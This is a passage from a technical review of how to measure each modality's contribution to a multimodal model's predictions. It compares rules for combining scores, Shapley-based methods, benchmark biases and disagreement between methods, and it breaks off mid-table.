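where s is the image's share according to the Shapley values from masking. If s is 60% and the traced totals are 8 for text and 2 for the image, λ is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The image's total becomes 12, which gives the required ratio of 60:40. After the correction, seven of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the example with the dogs were image patches.

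Yuan and colleagues tested each component by restoring masked tokens in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the original response became likely again. A higher score means a faster recovery.

| Version of VTRACE | Recovery score, image and text tokens together |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 |
| Without rescaling the image scores | 0.602 |

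Following the indirect paths makes by far the largest difference in this test. Rescaling adds little, even though it can greatly change the balance between image and text, so the test is a weak check on that balance. Rescaling also means that VTRACE's overall modality share comes from masking, so agreement between that share and an ablation is not independent evidence for the trace. The share depends on the choice of masking token, just as other masking results depend on the stand-in used. The formula for λ requires both Shapley values to be positive, which compensation or a poor stand-in can prevent.

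## From token scores to one number per modality

Papers often describe in only a line or two how they combine token scores into a modality share. This step can determine which modality appears dominant, even when every token's score is correct.

### Scores with opposite signs

Suppose a pneumonia model adds up scores for the words in a patient's notes and the patches of an X-ray. The notes contain two words, "fever" with a score of +3 and "vaccinated" with a score of −3. Two patches of the X-ray score +1 each.

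| Rule | Text | Image | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The plain sum gives the image all the credit, since deleting the notes would leave the logit unchanged. The absolute sum gives the notes most of the credit, because each word moves the logit three times as far as each patch. A doctor who wants to know whether the notes as a whole changed the diagnosis needs the plain sum. If the doctor suspects that a word in the notes is a typo, the absolute scores are more useful, because they show how far a single word can move the logit.

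MM-SHAP and its successors use the absolute values of token scores. With this rule, *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* found that audio had a 50% share in MU-LLaMA, a model that answers questions about music, and a 23% share in Qwen-Audio. But MU-LLaMA's negative audio scores were as strong as its positive ones, so the 50% share shows that audio affected the model's output, but its net support for the chosen answers may have been small.

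Plain sums have a drawback too, since they don't always give sensible percentages. If the text contributes −1.5 and the image +2, the total is 0.5, and the shares are −300% and 400%. Cascone and colleagues accept such results and report signed shares. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, for example, generated text supplied −26% of the logit for words naming the source of a sound. Reporting each modality's positive and negative totals separately would avoid the problem. In the example above, the text would get +3 and −3, and the image +2 and 0.

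### Totals and averages

Modalities often have very different numbers of tokens, so some researchers average the scores instead of adding them. Suppose a video adds 6 to the logit of an answer, spread evenly over its frames, and a ten-word question adds 3.

| Frames sampled | Score per frame | Score per word | Video's share of the totals | Video's share of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 67% |
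| 60 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% | 25% |

The video supplies the same evidence in both rows, but sampling it more densely makes the question dominant by the average.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed both kinds of score for six video models. They used 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks, and treated the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities. Each player was a whole frame or a single word, number or punctuation mark. They hid a frame by setting it to zero and a word by replacing it with a blank space. They then used 5,000 sampled coalitions to estimate each player's Shapley value for the logit of the correct option.

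Their Modality Contribution (MC) is a modality's share of the absolute total:

MC(m) = Σ |φⱼ| over the features of m / Σ |φⱼ| over all features.

Their Per-Feature Contribution (PFC) first divides each modality's total by its number of features, n(m), as the Modality Dominance Index does with attention:

M(m) = Σ |φⱼ| over the features of m / n(m), and PFC(m) = M(m) / [M(video) + M(question) + M(answers)].

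The table shows the video's scores on EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute videos filmed from the wearer's point of view.

| Model | Frames | Video, MC | Video, PFC | Accuracy | Accuracy lost without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 20% | 0 points |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 36% | 14 points |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 56% | 18 points |
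| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 26 points |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 48% | 10 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 26 points |

VideoLLaMA3 relies more on video than InternVideo does according to MC (0.30 against 0.20), but much less according to PFC (0.14 against 0.51). FrozenBiLM ranks last in video reliance under MC and second under PFC. The dominant modality can also change within a single model. In InternVideo, the answer options have the highest MC (0.44) and the lowest PFC (0.13), while the video has the lowest MC and the highest PFC.

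Nearly all of this comes from the lengths of the inputs. The EgoSchema questions average 24 words and their answer options 109. Dividing each published MC value by the length of its input, in words or frames, gives a video PFC of about 0.52 for InternVideo and 0.13 for VideoLLaMA3, almost exactly the published values. If VideoLLaMA3's 30% had come from ten frames instead of 180, its video PFC would have been about 0.73.

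PFC still depends on modality length, although Pollard and Wray present their scores as independent of it. It removes the advantage that a long video gets from having many small scores. But neighbouring frames usually show almost the same thing, so dividing by their number penalises a model for receiving more of them. A low PFC is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models undervalue frames compared with text. Pollard and Wray also note that video as a whole is still highly relevant in the models that take many frames.

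The accuracy figures agree somewhat better with the totals than with the averages. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 lost the most accuracy without the video, although both have a low PFC. FrozenBiLM lost none, but its accuracy with the video was already at chance level for five options. Six models with 50 questions each are too little data to decide between totals and averages, and a loss of accuracy measures how much a model needs the video rather than how much it uses it.

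The total of a modality's token scores measures how much that modality, as the model received it, contributed to this prediction. The average measures how much a typical frame or word contributed. To find out which modality dominated, we need the total. The average could help an engineer find where a model uses many tokens with little effect, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one frame. If two frames are nearly identical, deleting either one alone may change nothing, even if their average score is high.

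Averaging the scores also reverses the ranking of sound and video in most of Cascone and colleagues' models. Their scores come from tracing logits, so the reversal isn't limited to Shapley values. These are the results from four of the nine models for words that name the source of a sound. The last two columns give the contribution in logit units per 1,000 positions.

| Model | Video's share of the logit | Audio's share of the logit | Video, per 1,000 positions | Audio, per 1,000 positions |
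|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41% | 5% | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25% | 2% | 0.72 | 6.84 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 29% | 10% | 8.32 | 1.24 |

Video has the larger total in every model, but audio contributes more per position in eight of the nine. The exception is VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, which, judging by its figures, has fewer positions for video than for audio.

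In video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B, audio's share rounds to zero, and audio did not outscore video for any of the words, but its average score per position is almost four times as high as video's. That higher average doesn't make the model audio-dominant, and Cascone and colleagues don't claim it does. They describe the score per position as "position-normalized support rather than modality importance" and compare it only within a model.

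### Giving each modality the same number of parts

Totals and averages give the same shares if every modality has the same number of parts, because the number cancels. Parcalabescu and Frank aim for this by matching the number of image patches to the caption's length, but the caption then affects how MM-SHAP measures the image. Rewriting a caption at twice the length changes the patches, although the photograph stays the same. This could matter, because the dominant modality in Gapp and colleagues' chest X-ray model changed with the size of the parts.

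The music study divides the audio into as many windows as there are text tokens. A ten-second clip with 100 text tokens gets windows of about 100 milliseconds, which the paper warns may be too short to contain anything meaningful to a listener. Removing a worked example from the prompt shortened the text and so lengthened the windows. Audio's share fell slightly, from 50% to 47% in MU-LLaMA and from 23% to 21% in Qwen-Audio. The small change is reassuring, but it reflects both the model having less text to use and the method cutting the audio more coarsely.

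*Dr. SHAP-AV*, which studies speech recognition from sound and lip movements, matches the parts by time. One of its models, Whisper-Flamingo, receives 50 audio features per second but 25 video features. The researchers hide the audio features in pairs, so that each player covers 0.04 seconds in either modality. This is easier to justify than matching patches to words, which have no shared unit like the second.

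### Tokens or modalities as players

Even with equal counts, another problem arises before anyone adds up the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the X-ray shows a cloudy area and the notes contain "cough" or "fever", and 0 otherwise. This patient's X-ray shows the cloudy area, and the notes contain both words.

If the three players are the image and the two words, the image changes the output whenever a word comes before it. This happens in four of the six orders, so the image's Shapley value is 2/3. Each word gets 1/6, which gives the text 1/3. If the players are the two modalities, whichever comes second changes the output, so each gets 1/2. In both cases, the scores are positive and exact, and they add up to 1.

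The gap grows with the number of words. If the model needs the image and any one of n words, the image gets n/(n + 1) at the token level. If it needs the image and all n words, each of the n + 1 players is equally likely to come last and complete the set, so the image gets only 1/(n + 1).

| What the model needs besides the image | Image's share, tokens as players | Image's share, modalities as players |
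|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 67% | 50% |
| Any one of nine words | 90% | 50% |
| All four pieces of one long word | 20% | 50% |

The last row is a problem for token-level methods because language models often split rare words such as "pneumothorax" into pieces, and the number of pieces has no medical meaning. The image would get 50% if the whole word were one player, but it gets only 20% when the word is split into four. Pollard and Wray avoid this by using whole words, which they chose because a word is the smallest unit that means something to a person.

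MM-SHAP forms coalitions of tokens without regard to modality, so that it can divide the credit fairly among tokens first and then add it up for each modality. But a fair division among tokens need not be fair among modalities. For a question about modalities, it seems better to make them the players. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, gives scores at both levels by averaging over only the orders in which each modality's tokens enter consecutively. In the example with "cough" and "fever", the image gets 1/2 and each word gets 1/4, so the words' scores add up to the text's modality-level value of 1/2.

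### Small errors that add up

Sampling errors in Shapley values no longer cancel once the signs are removed, as the "no fever" example showed. If a modality has many tokens, these errors can add up to a large share even if the model doesn't use that modality.

Suppose a model doesn't use a 180-frame video, and the estimated frame scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each of the question's 20 words scores 0.1. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation.

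| Rule | Video | Text | Video's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | About 0 | 2 | About 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.44 | 2 | 42% |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.13 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Average absolute value | 0.008 | 0.1 | 7% |

The usual rule gives 42% of the credit to a video that the model doesn't use. Sampling four times as many coalitions would halve the errors, but the video would still get 26%.

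The problem affects some estimators more than others. An estimator that adds tokens one at a time assigns exactly zero to a token that never changes the output. KernelSHAP, which fits an equation to a sample of coalitions, can assign such a token a nonzero value by chance. Real models also rarely ignore an input completely, and blanking any frame may shift the logit slightly for reasons unrelated to what the frame shows.

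Some of Pollard and Wray's results look like noise of this kind. In VideoLLaMA3, frames with almost identical content got very different scores. For a question about a playing card, the frame that showed the card scored close to zero. The ranking of frames by absolute score was also almost uncorrelated with the ranking Google's Gemini model gave when told to order them by importance for answering the question. Pollard and Wray chose 5,000 coalitions after checking the error for FrozenBiLM, which receives ten frames, and used the same number for VideoLLaMA3, which receives 180.

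The frame scores do carry some information, though. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema rose from 70% to 82% when Pollard and Wray hid the frames with negative scores, and fell to 64% when they instead hid those with positive scores. Random scores would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although the changes amount to only six and three questions. So part of the video's MC of 0.30 probably reflects real use, but the published score doesn't show how much.

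Estimation error may also explain part of the main finding of *Dr. SHAP-AV*. With background noise ten times as powerful as the speech, audio still had a 38–46% share in most of the models, which the paper interprets as a persistent bias towards audio. But when two modalities have equal numbers of players, pure estimation error would give each 50%, so any error pulls the shares towards the middle. The paper reports that smaller samples of coalitions gave more variable results, particularly in heavy noise. Taking absolute values also gives audio credit when it pushes the model away from the word it produced. Estimation error can't be the whole explanation, since audio's share fell from 63–73% in clean conditions. Replacing the sound with a recording unrelated to the speaker would show what share remains when the audio contains no useful information.

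Repeating the estimate helps if researchers average each token's signed scores over the runs before taking absolute values. Averaging the modality shares computed from each run leaves the upward error in place.

### Squares, sparsity and scale

The noise example supports the pooling rule that Jain and colleagues chose for their household robots, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). This rule cut the unused video's share from 42% to 23%. They considered using only the largest absolute score, but rejected it because it ignores the other features.

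The L2 norm also depends on the number of parts. If we cut an image patch with a score of 1 into four parts that score 0.25 each, the sum stays at 1 but the L2 norm falls to 0.5. Evidence spread over many image patches therefore counts for less than the same amount of evidence in a single word.

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, try to remove small scores before adding anything up. Their method hides random combinations of image regions, words and other inputs, and records the model's output yᵢ for each combination. It then fits a linear equation with one coefficient βⱼ per input part, by minimising

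(1/2N) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖ + λρ Σ |βⱼ|.

Here N is the number of combinations, zᵢⱼ is 1 if part j is visible in combination i and 0 if it is hidden, and πᵢ is a weight that is larger for combinations closer to the original input. The first term measures how badly the equation fits. The second penalises the L2 norm of each modality's coefficients, ‖βₘ‖, and can set all of a modality's coefficients to zero. The third can set the coefficients of individual parts to zero. λ controls the overall strength of the penalties, and ρ controls the balance between them.

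The weight τₘ grows with the square root of the number of parts in modality m, as does the L2 norm of pure noise, so a modality gets no automatic advantage from having many parts. In the example of the unused video, a strong enough penalty would remove most or all of the frames' scores, but it would also remove weak evidence the model relied on.

Some noise remains with LEMON. Qin and colleagues ran it repeatedly on two image-and-text models, and the rankings of the parts correlated between runs at an average of only 0.68 for CLIP and 0.60 for LXMERT. They suggest reporting the median share over several runs.

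Their paper also ranks modalities by the L2 norm of the coefficients but reports each modality's share of the sum of their absolute values. Suppose nine image regions each have a coefficient of 1 and a single word has a coefficient of 5. The L2 norms are 3 for the image and 5 for the text, so the text ranks first. The absolute sums are 9 and 5, so the image has the larger share, 64%.

Qin and colleagues tested LEMON on a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs such as heart rate. Averaged over 24 findings, the shares were 68% for the image, 26% for the text and 6% for the vital signs. In one case of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the word "edema" in the text had a coefficient of 29.66, and the next word had 0.18. Text would dominate that explanation under almost any rule for combining the coefficients. The choice of rule matters more when an abnormality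 covers many regions of the X-ray and no single region has a large coefficient.

The shares also depend on the scale of the coefficients. LEMON standardises each part's column of zeros and ones, which multiplies the part's coefficient by the column's standard deviation. If an image region and a word each change the output by 2, but the region is hidden half the time and the word 10% of the time, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. The coefficients are then 1 and 0.6, so the image gets 62.5% of the credit instead of 50%.

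Qin and colleagues propose, as future work, normalising the coefficients within each modality before computing the shares, so that the shares are less sensitive to scaling. Dividing by the number of parts would turn the totals into averages. Dividing by the largest coefficient in each modality would remove differences that the shares should show. For example, an image with two regions whose coefficients are 1 and a text with two words whose coefficients are 10 would each get a 50% share.

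## How the data and the task change the estimate

A modality's share can change even when the model and the method stay the same and only the examples change. In *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2024) tested FrozenBiLM on two groups of questions from TVQA, a dataset about clips from six television shows. They replaced a clip's subtitles or video frames with those of another clip and measured how often the model still answered correctly.

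| Questions | Original inputs | Subtitles swapped | Video swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the subtitles | 95.5% | 31.3% | 96.3% |
| Answerable from the video | 75.4% | 73.4% | 41.5% |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that FrozenBiLM ignores the video, and someone who saw only the second would conclude that it ignores the subtitles.

### Questions that one modality can answer

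Park and colleagues chose the two groups with their Modality Importance Score (MIS), which they compute for each question from the answers of a separate model, GPT-4 Turbo. With video and subtitles, it is

MIS(video) = A(both) − A(subtitles) and MIS(subtitles) = A(both) − A(video),

where A is 1 if GPT-4 Turbo answers correctly with those inputs and 0 if it doesn't. This is the removal rule applied to one question at a time. A score of 1 means that adding the modality corrected a wrong answer, and −1 means that it spoiled a right one.

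The two scores determine each question's type. The table shows how common each type was in TVQA, LifeQA (questions about everyday YouTube videos) and AVQA (questions about objects that make sounds).

| Type | Video alone | Subtitles alone | Both | TVQA | LifeQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle-biased | Wrong | Right | Either | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| Video-biased | Right | Wrong | Either | 34% | 34% | 12% |
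| Complementary | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Answerable either way | Right | Right | Right | 35% | 36% | 79% |
| Never answered | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7% | 8% | 4% |

Very few questions required both modalities, although most of those in AVQA were designed to. When a question can be answered from either modality alone, removing one changes little, so an ablation on AVQA could make it look as if a model hardly used either.

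The 79% is probably too high, though. AVQA has no subtitles, so Park and colleagues used the dataset's sound labels, such as "civil defense siren", which can give the answer away. Some of these questions may also be answerable from their wording alone, but they didn't run GPT-4 Turbo without the two modalities to check. When a clip was too long, they split it into segments and counted the question as correct if any segment produced the right answer. With five options and three segments, random guessing would succeed 49% of the time.

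The score also depends on what GPT-4 Turbo can extract from the video. People could answer 8 of 11 "never answered" questions from the video alone. But the human answers support the main finding, because none of the questions on which participants agreed required both modalities. Four participants each answered 197 TVQA questions.

Average accuracy can't show how many questions need both modalities. In the original TVQA tests, people scored 62% with the video, 73% with the subtitles and 89% with both, which the TVQA paper took as evidence that the questions need both. But people would get the same three scores if no question needed both, as long as 46% of the questions were answerable from either one alone, 27% only from the subtitles and 16% only from the video.

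### Choosing an answer or describing a sound

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, by Morais and Fuentes, measured the audio shares given earlier (23% for Qwen-Audio and 50% for MU-LLaMA) on MuChoMusic, a set of multiple-choice questions about music. Qwen-Audio relied less on the audio but was more accurate, answering 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for MU-LLaMA.

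The questions may explain this. Morais and Fuentes cite earlier work showing that two of the four options are often unrelated to the question. A language model that rules those out without any audio can guess between the other two and score 50%, more than Qwen-Audio scored with the music.

When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its average audio share rose to about 73%. (The paper prints "0.73%", but it describes an increase from 0.23, so the figure must be 0.73.)

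Part of this rise may come from the method. For the multiple-choice test, it split each clip into as many parts as the text had tokens. The description test kept the same number of audio parts, but a request to describe a clip is presumably much shorter than a question with four options and a worked example, so the text's total includes fewer scores. Some of the rise is probably real, because the shorter text also gives the model less to use, with no options to choose from or copy.

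A model can still use the sound when audio has a low share on multiple-choice questions. In one of these questions, Qwen-Audio correctly answered that the piece contained a bell sound effect. The audio scores supporting the word "bell" were concentrated where the bell rings in the clip.

### Adding wrong answers

The number of answer options also affects the estimate. Pollard and Wray gave each question 5 to 20 extra wrong answers taken from other questions in the same dataset. As they added more, the Per-Feature Contribution of the answers fell and that of the video and the question rose.

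This score averages over frames or words, so it can change even if each modality's total contribution stays the same. With the original 5 answer options, VideoLLaMA3's scores on EgoSchema were 0.14 for the video, 0.40 for the question and 0.46 for the answers. Increasing the options to 25 makes the answer text about five times as long. If the totals stayed the same, the average per answer word would fall to a fifth of its original value, and the video's score would rise to about 0.22.

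Accuracy without the video is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on this average. These are the results for two models on EgoSchema.

| Wrong answers added | VideoLLaMA3, with video | VideoLLaMA3, without | LLaVA-Video, with video | LLaVA-Video, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 44% | 72% | 46% |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 66% | 26% |
| 10 | 68% | 28% | 68% | 20% |
| 15 | 66% | 32% | 66% | 32% |
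| 20 | 74% | 26% | 68% | 20% |

Adding more answer options made little difference to accuracy when the model had the video, but lowered it considerably when the model didn't. This is probably because the added answers describe other videos, so a model given the right video can easily rule them out. Guessing also succeeds less often when there are more options.

The effect is weaker on LVBench, a set of questions about videos roughly an hour long. Removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 20 points with the original answer options and by 3–18 points when more options were added. Pollard and Wray cite the 15-point loss with ten added options as support for their conclusion, but it is smaller than the 20-point loss with the original options. Each dataset also has so few questions that a single one changes the score by about two points.

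### Longer text

Hasić and colleagues used their counterfactual method on 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. They grouped the cases by description length and measured each modality's share for a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash.

| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
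| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The dominant modality changes from the image to the text as the descriptions get longer. Hasić and colleagues relate this to *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Thomas Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which they say found that models use the text over the image as the text provides more information.

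The dermatology result is weaker evidence for this than it looks in the table. The rank correlation between description length and text share was only 0.36, so length leaves most of the variation between cases unexplained. The groups also contain different patients, and doctors may write more about conditions that are hard to recognise from a photograph. A longer description also gives the method more sentences to edit, which could make it easier to find an edit that changes the prediction. Shortening the description of the same patient would separate these explanations.

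The video studies show a similar pattern. The next table gives video's share of the absolute Shapley total for each of Pollard and Wray's four datasets.

| Dataset | Words in question and answers | VideoLLaMA2 | LLaVA-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 133 | 11% | 15% |
| HD-EPIC | 78 | 17% | 19% |
| LVBench | 39 | 23% | 26% |
| MVBench | 29 | 19% | 23% |

Both models have their lowest video share on the dataset with the most text. The datasets also differ in subject and video length, so the amount of text is only one possible cause. Estimation error may also explain part of the pattern, since a longer text has more absolute scores to add up.

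### Noise

Noise is easier to study because researchers can add it to the same recording. *Dr. SHAP-AV* did this for its speech-recognition models. The table shows audio's share on LRS2, a collection of clips from BBC programmes. At 0 decibels, the noise is as powerful as the speech, and at −10 it is ten times as powerful.

| Model | Clean speech | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65% | 62% | 46% |
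| Omni-AVSR | 60% | 57% | 43% |
| Auto-AVSR | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 95% | 93% | 88% |

Auto-AVSR barely responds to the noise. The paper attributes this to the part of the network that joins sound and video, which applies the same learned weights whatever the quality of the sound. If so, Auto-AVSR's share reflects a real limitation of the model. The other models shift towards the video, mostly once the noise is louder than the speech.

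The kind of noise matters as well as its volume. The table's main tests used babble, the sound of many people talking at once. At −10 decibels, babble led to errors in 26–41% of words, compared with 3–8% for music and environmental sounds. Audio's share also fell less with music and environmental sounds, as one would expect if the models could still recognize the speech.

Whether a particular recording was hard to recognise made little difference. At −10 decibels, Omni-AVSR's audio share was 45–46% both for recordings it transcribed well and for those it transcribed badly. Longer recordings lowered the audio share in Whisper-Flamingo, from 75% to 69% in clean speech and from 42% to 33% in noise, but slightly raised it in Omni-AVSR. (These figures come from LRS3, a collection of TED talks.)

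Hasić and colleagues degraded images and text in steps of 10% and found that credit moved to the intact modality. When they removed one modality's content completely, the other got 100% of the credit. This happens whenever one modality's input is the same in all the combinations the method compares. For example, if a patient's X-ray is blank, the notes get all the credit even if they contain almost no useful evidence.

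### Missing scans and different hospitals

Missing data can also change a dataset's average shares. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model that generates any missing modality from the others and keeps track of which inputs are real. The researchers took patients with complete data, hid one modality at a time and had the model generate it. Every modality contributed less when generated than when real, as the researchers intended.

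Suppose an MRI scan's share of the prediction is 40% when the scan is real and 25% when the model generates it. With the same model, a hospital that scans 90% of its patients would measure an average MRI share of 38.5%, and one that scans 20% would measure 28%. Kamalov found that the share of a generated or filled-in scan also depends on the reference value.

Apart from their missing scans, hospitals also differ in their patients, their equipment and how their doctors write notes. Several studies give indirect evidence that these other differences could change what a model relies on.

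*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found that brain imaging was the weakest single predictor of the diagnosis in one group of patients and the strongest in a second group from a different research programme. This comparison measures how informative the images are on their own, and a model that combines them with clinical data may rely on them to a different degree.

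In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), which used Swedish patient records, text had the highest SHAP importance for colon and lung cancer, medication for prostate cancer, and fixed patient data for breast cancer. *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* found that images contributed most to diagnosing chest conditions, while measurements over time contributed most to predicting how long patients would stay and whether they would die within 48 hours. These results compare diseases and tasks, so they don't show how each modality's contribution changes when a model moves to another hospital.

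*Dr. SHAP-AV* tested some of the same designs on two collections, BBC clips and TED talks. At −10 decibels, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share was 88% on the BBC clips and 40% on the TED talks. The paper concludes that such patterns depend on the architecture and not on the dataset, but this result is a clear exception. It suggests that the exception arose because the model's video encoder had been tuned on the TED talks. However, the versions tested on the two collections were trained differently, so the model changed along with the data.

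The most direct evidence comes from an artificial difference between hospitals. Hasić and colleagues trained the chest X-ray classifier with the hospital marker on 6% of the X-rays, all of them labeled "abnormal". On X-rays without the marker, the text's share averaged 72% and the image's 19%. On X-rays where the marker determined the prediction, the image's share was 78% and the text's 16%. The classifier and the method were the same, so a small mark in the corner of an image was enough to change the dominant modality.

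A direct test would run one trained model on patients from two real hospitals, using the same stand-ins for both, and compare the shares. Even simpler checks are uncommon. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviewed an older and a newer group of clinical studies. Only 28% of the older studies and an estimated 21% of the newer ones tested both the multimodal model and its comparator on data from a different site, population or setting. About 4% of the older studies and about 7% of the newer ones tested the model with a whole modality missing.

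### Averages that hide two groups

Suppose two models diagnose 100 patients from X-rays and notes. For half the patients, the notes already name the disease.

| X-ray's share | Notes name the disease (50 patients) | Notes don't (50 patients) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but a doctor would need to know which model made the diagnosis, because model B is likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis from a patient's notes. The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 80% of patients have the disease named in their notes, model A's average stays at 50% and model B's falls to 26%.

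A small group is even easier to miss. If 6% of X-rays had the hospital marker and the shares matched those Hasić and colleagues found, the average image share would be about 22%, compared with 19% without any markers. Few people would investigate a three-point difference, even though the marker would determine the prediction for every patient in that 6%.

An average sometimes describes most patients fairly well. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) predicts deaths in intensive care from clinical notes and vital signs. The notes' median share was about 37%, their share was between 25% and 45% in roughly half the cases, and either modality's share rarely exceeded 80%. Researchers can publish this spread without extra measurements, since they need the individual shares to compute the average.

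A histogram shows two groups only if their shares differ, and it doesn't explain what separates them. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025), which swaps images or text between examples to measure how much a dataset depends on each modality, therefore calls for analyzing subgroups separately. It also warns that results from a single model may be specific to that model. For the patients above, it would be enough to report the shares separately for notes that name the disease and notes that don't.

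### What one dataset can show

If the measurement is sound, a high share on one dataset shows that the model can use that modality, but a low share may only mean that the examples didn't require it. For example, Qwen-Audio's 23% share on multiple-choice questions would have been a poor predictor of its 73% share on descriptions.

The ranking of models by how much they rely on audio may change with the noise level, so any such ranking needs to specify it. In clean speech, Llama-AVSR and Omni-AVSR both rely more on audio than Auto-AVSR does, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels they both rely on it less than Auto-AVSR does.

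Shares can also be stable across datasets. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) computed Shapley values from the accuracy of models that take video, sound and text, using both synthetic and real data. For the three models with published percentages, each modality's share differed by at most three percentage points between the synthetic and real data. A researcher can learn whether shares are stable only by testing on a second dataset.

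When that isn't possible, a hospital can roughly predict the shares from those measured for separate groups of patients. If it knows how often its notes name the disease, it can weight model B's 10% and 90% accordingly, as in the calculation that gave 26%. This works only if the model treats each kind of patient the same way in both places. If the new hospital's X-rays carry a marker that the model has learned to use, the prediction will be wrong for both groups.

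## Testing the methods on models whose reliance is known

Two methods can give different results for which modality is dominant because they measure different quantities, or because one of them is wrong. To find out which, researchers need a model whose reliance on each modality they already know. Few studies have one, so most comparisons only measure how well the methods agree with each other.

### Measures of disagreement

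Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Twenty-one of them had often received conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. To detect conflict, they compared the highest-scoring inputs, the order of those inputs and the signs of their scores. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

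Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four compare the k inputs that have the largest absolute scores in each explanation, and the last two compare any inputs the user chooses.

- Feature agreement: the fraction of the k inputs that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement: the fraction that appear in both lists at the same rank.
- Sign agreement: the fraction that appear in both lists with the same sign.
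- Signed rank agreement: the fraction that match in both rank and sign.
- Rank correlation: Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
- Pairwise rank agreement: the fraction of pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order.

If one method's top three words are "cough", "fever" and "smoker", and another method's are "fever", "cough" and "asthma", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

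These measures work well for long lists of words but poorly for modalities, because there are so few to rank. Ignoring ties, the rank correlation with two modalities is always 1 or −1, so image shares of 51% and 99% count as perfect agreement, while shares of 51% and 49% count as complete disagreement. With three modalities, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

Two methods can also agree often by chance. If each ranks text as the larger contributor for 90% of examples, independently of the other, they agree on 82% of them. The difference in percentage points between the shares they assign is more informative, although it still depends on the choices made in computing each share.

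### Agreement on the wrong answer

Methods can agree because they work in similar ways. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other, so a vote among the four would be closer to a vote between two.

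Sometimes two methods are practically the same. Cascone and colleagues found that DPA, with its default settings, follows the same rules as AttnLRP. When they ran the published code for both, the scores differed by at most about one part in a million.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of the two options, they chose it 67% of the time.

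### Digits and codes

Hasić and colleagues built classifiers for which they knew the dominant modality. Each example pairs a picture of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record that contains a number. They chose the digit and the number independently, then trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the number. Each classifier consists of a small network on top of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes images and text as input.

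The first classifier was right on 95.4% of test examples and the second on 100%. Since the record reveals nothing about the digit, the first must have used the image and the second must have used the text.

Hasić and colleagues compared eight methods, including six described in earlier sections. The other two are EAGLE, which searches for the parts of the input that are sufficient and necessary for an output, and *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which combines scores for each modality's parts with a separate analysis of interactions. The table shows averages over 100 inputs per classifier and three random seeds. A method scores a hit when it gives the larger share to the modality that the classifier depends on.

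| Method | Image decides, image : text | Hits | Text decides, image : text | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
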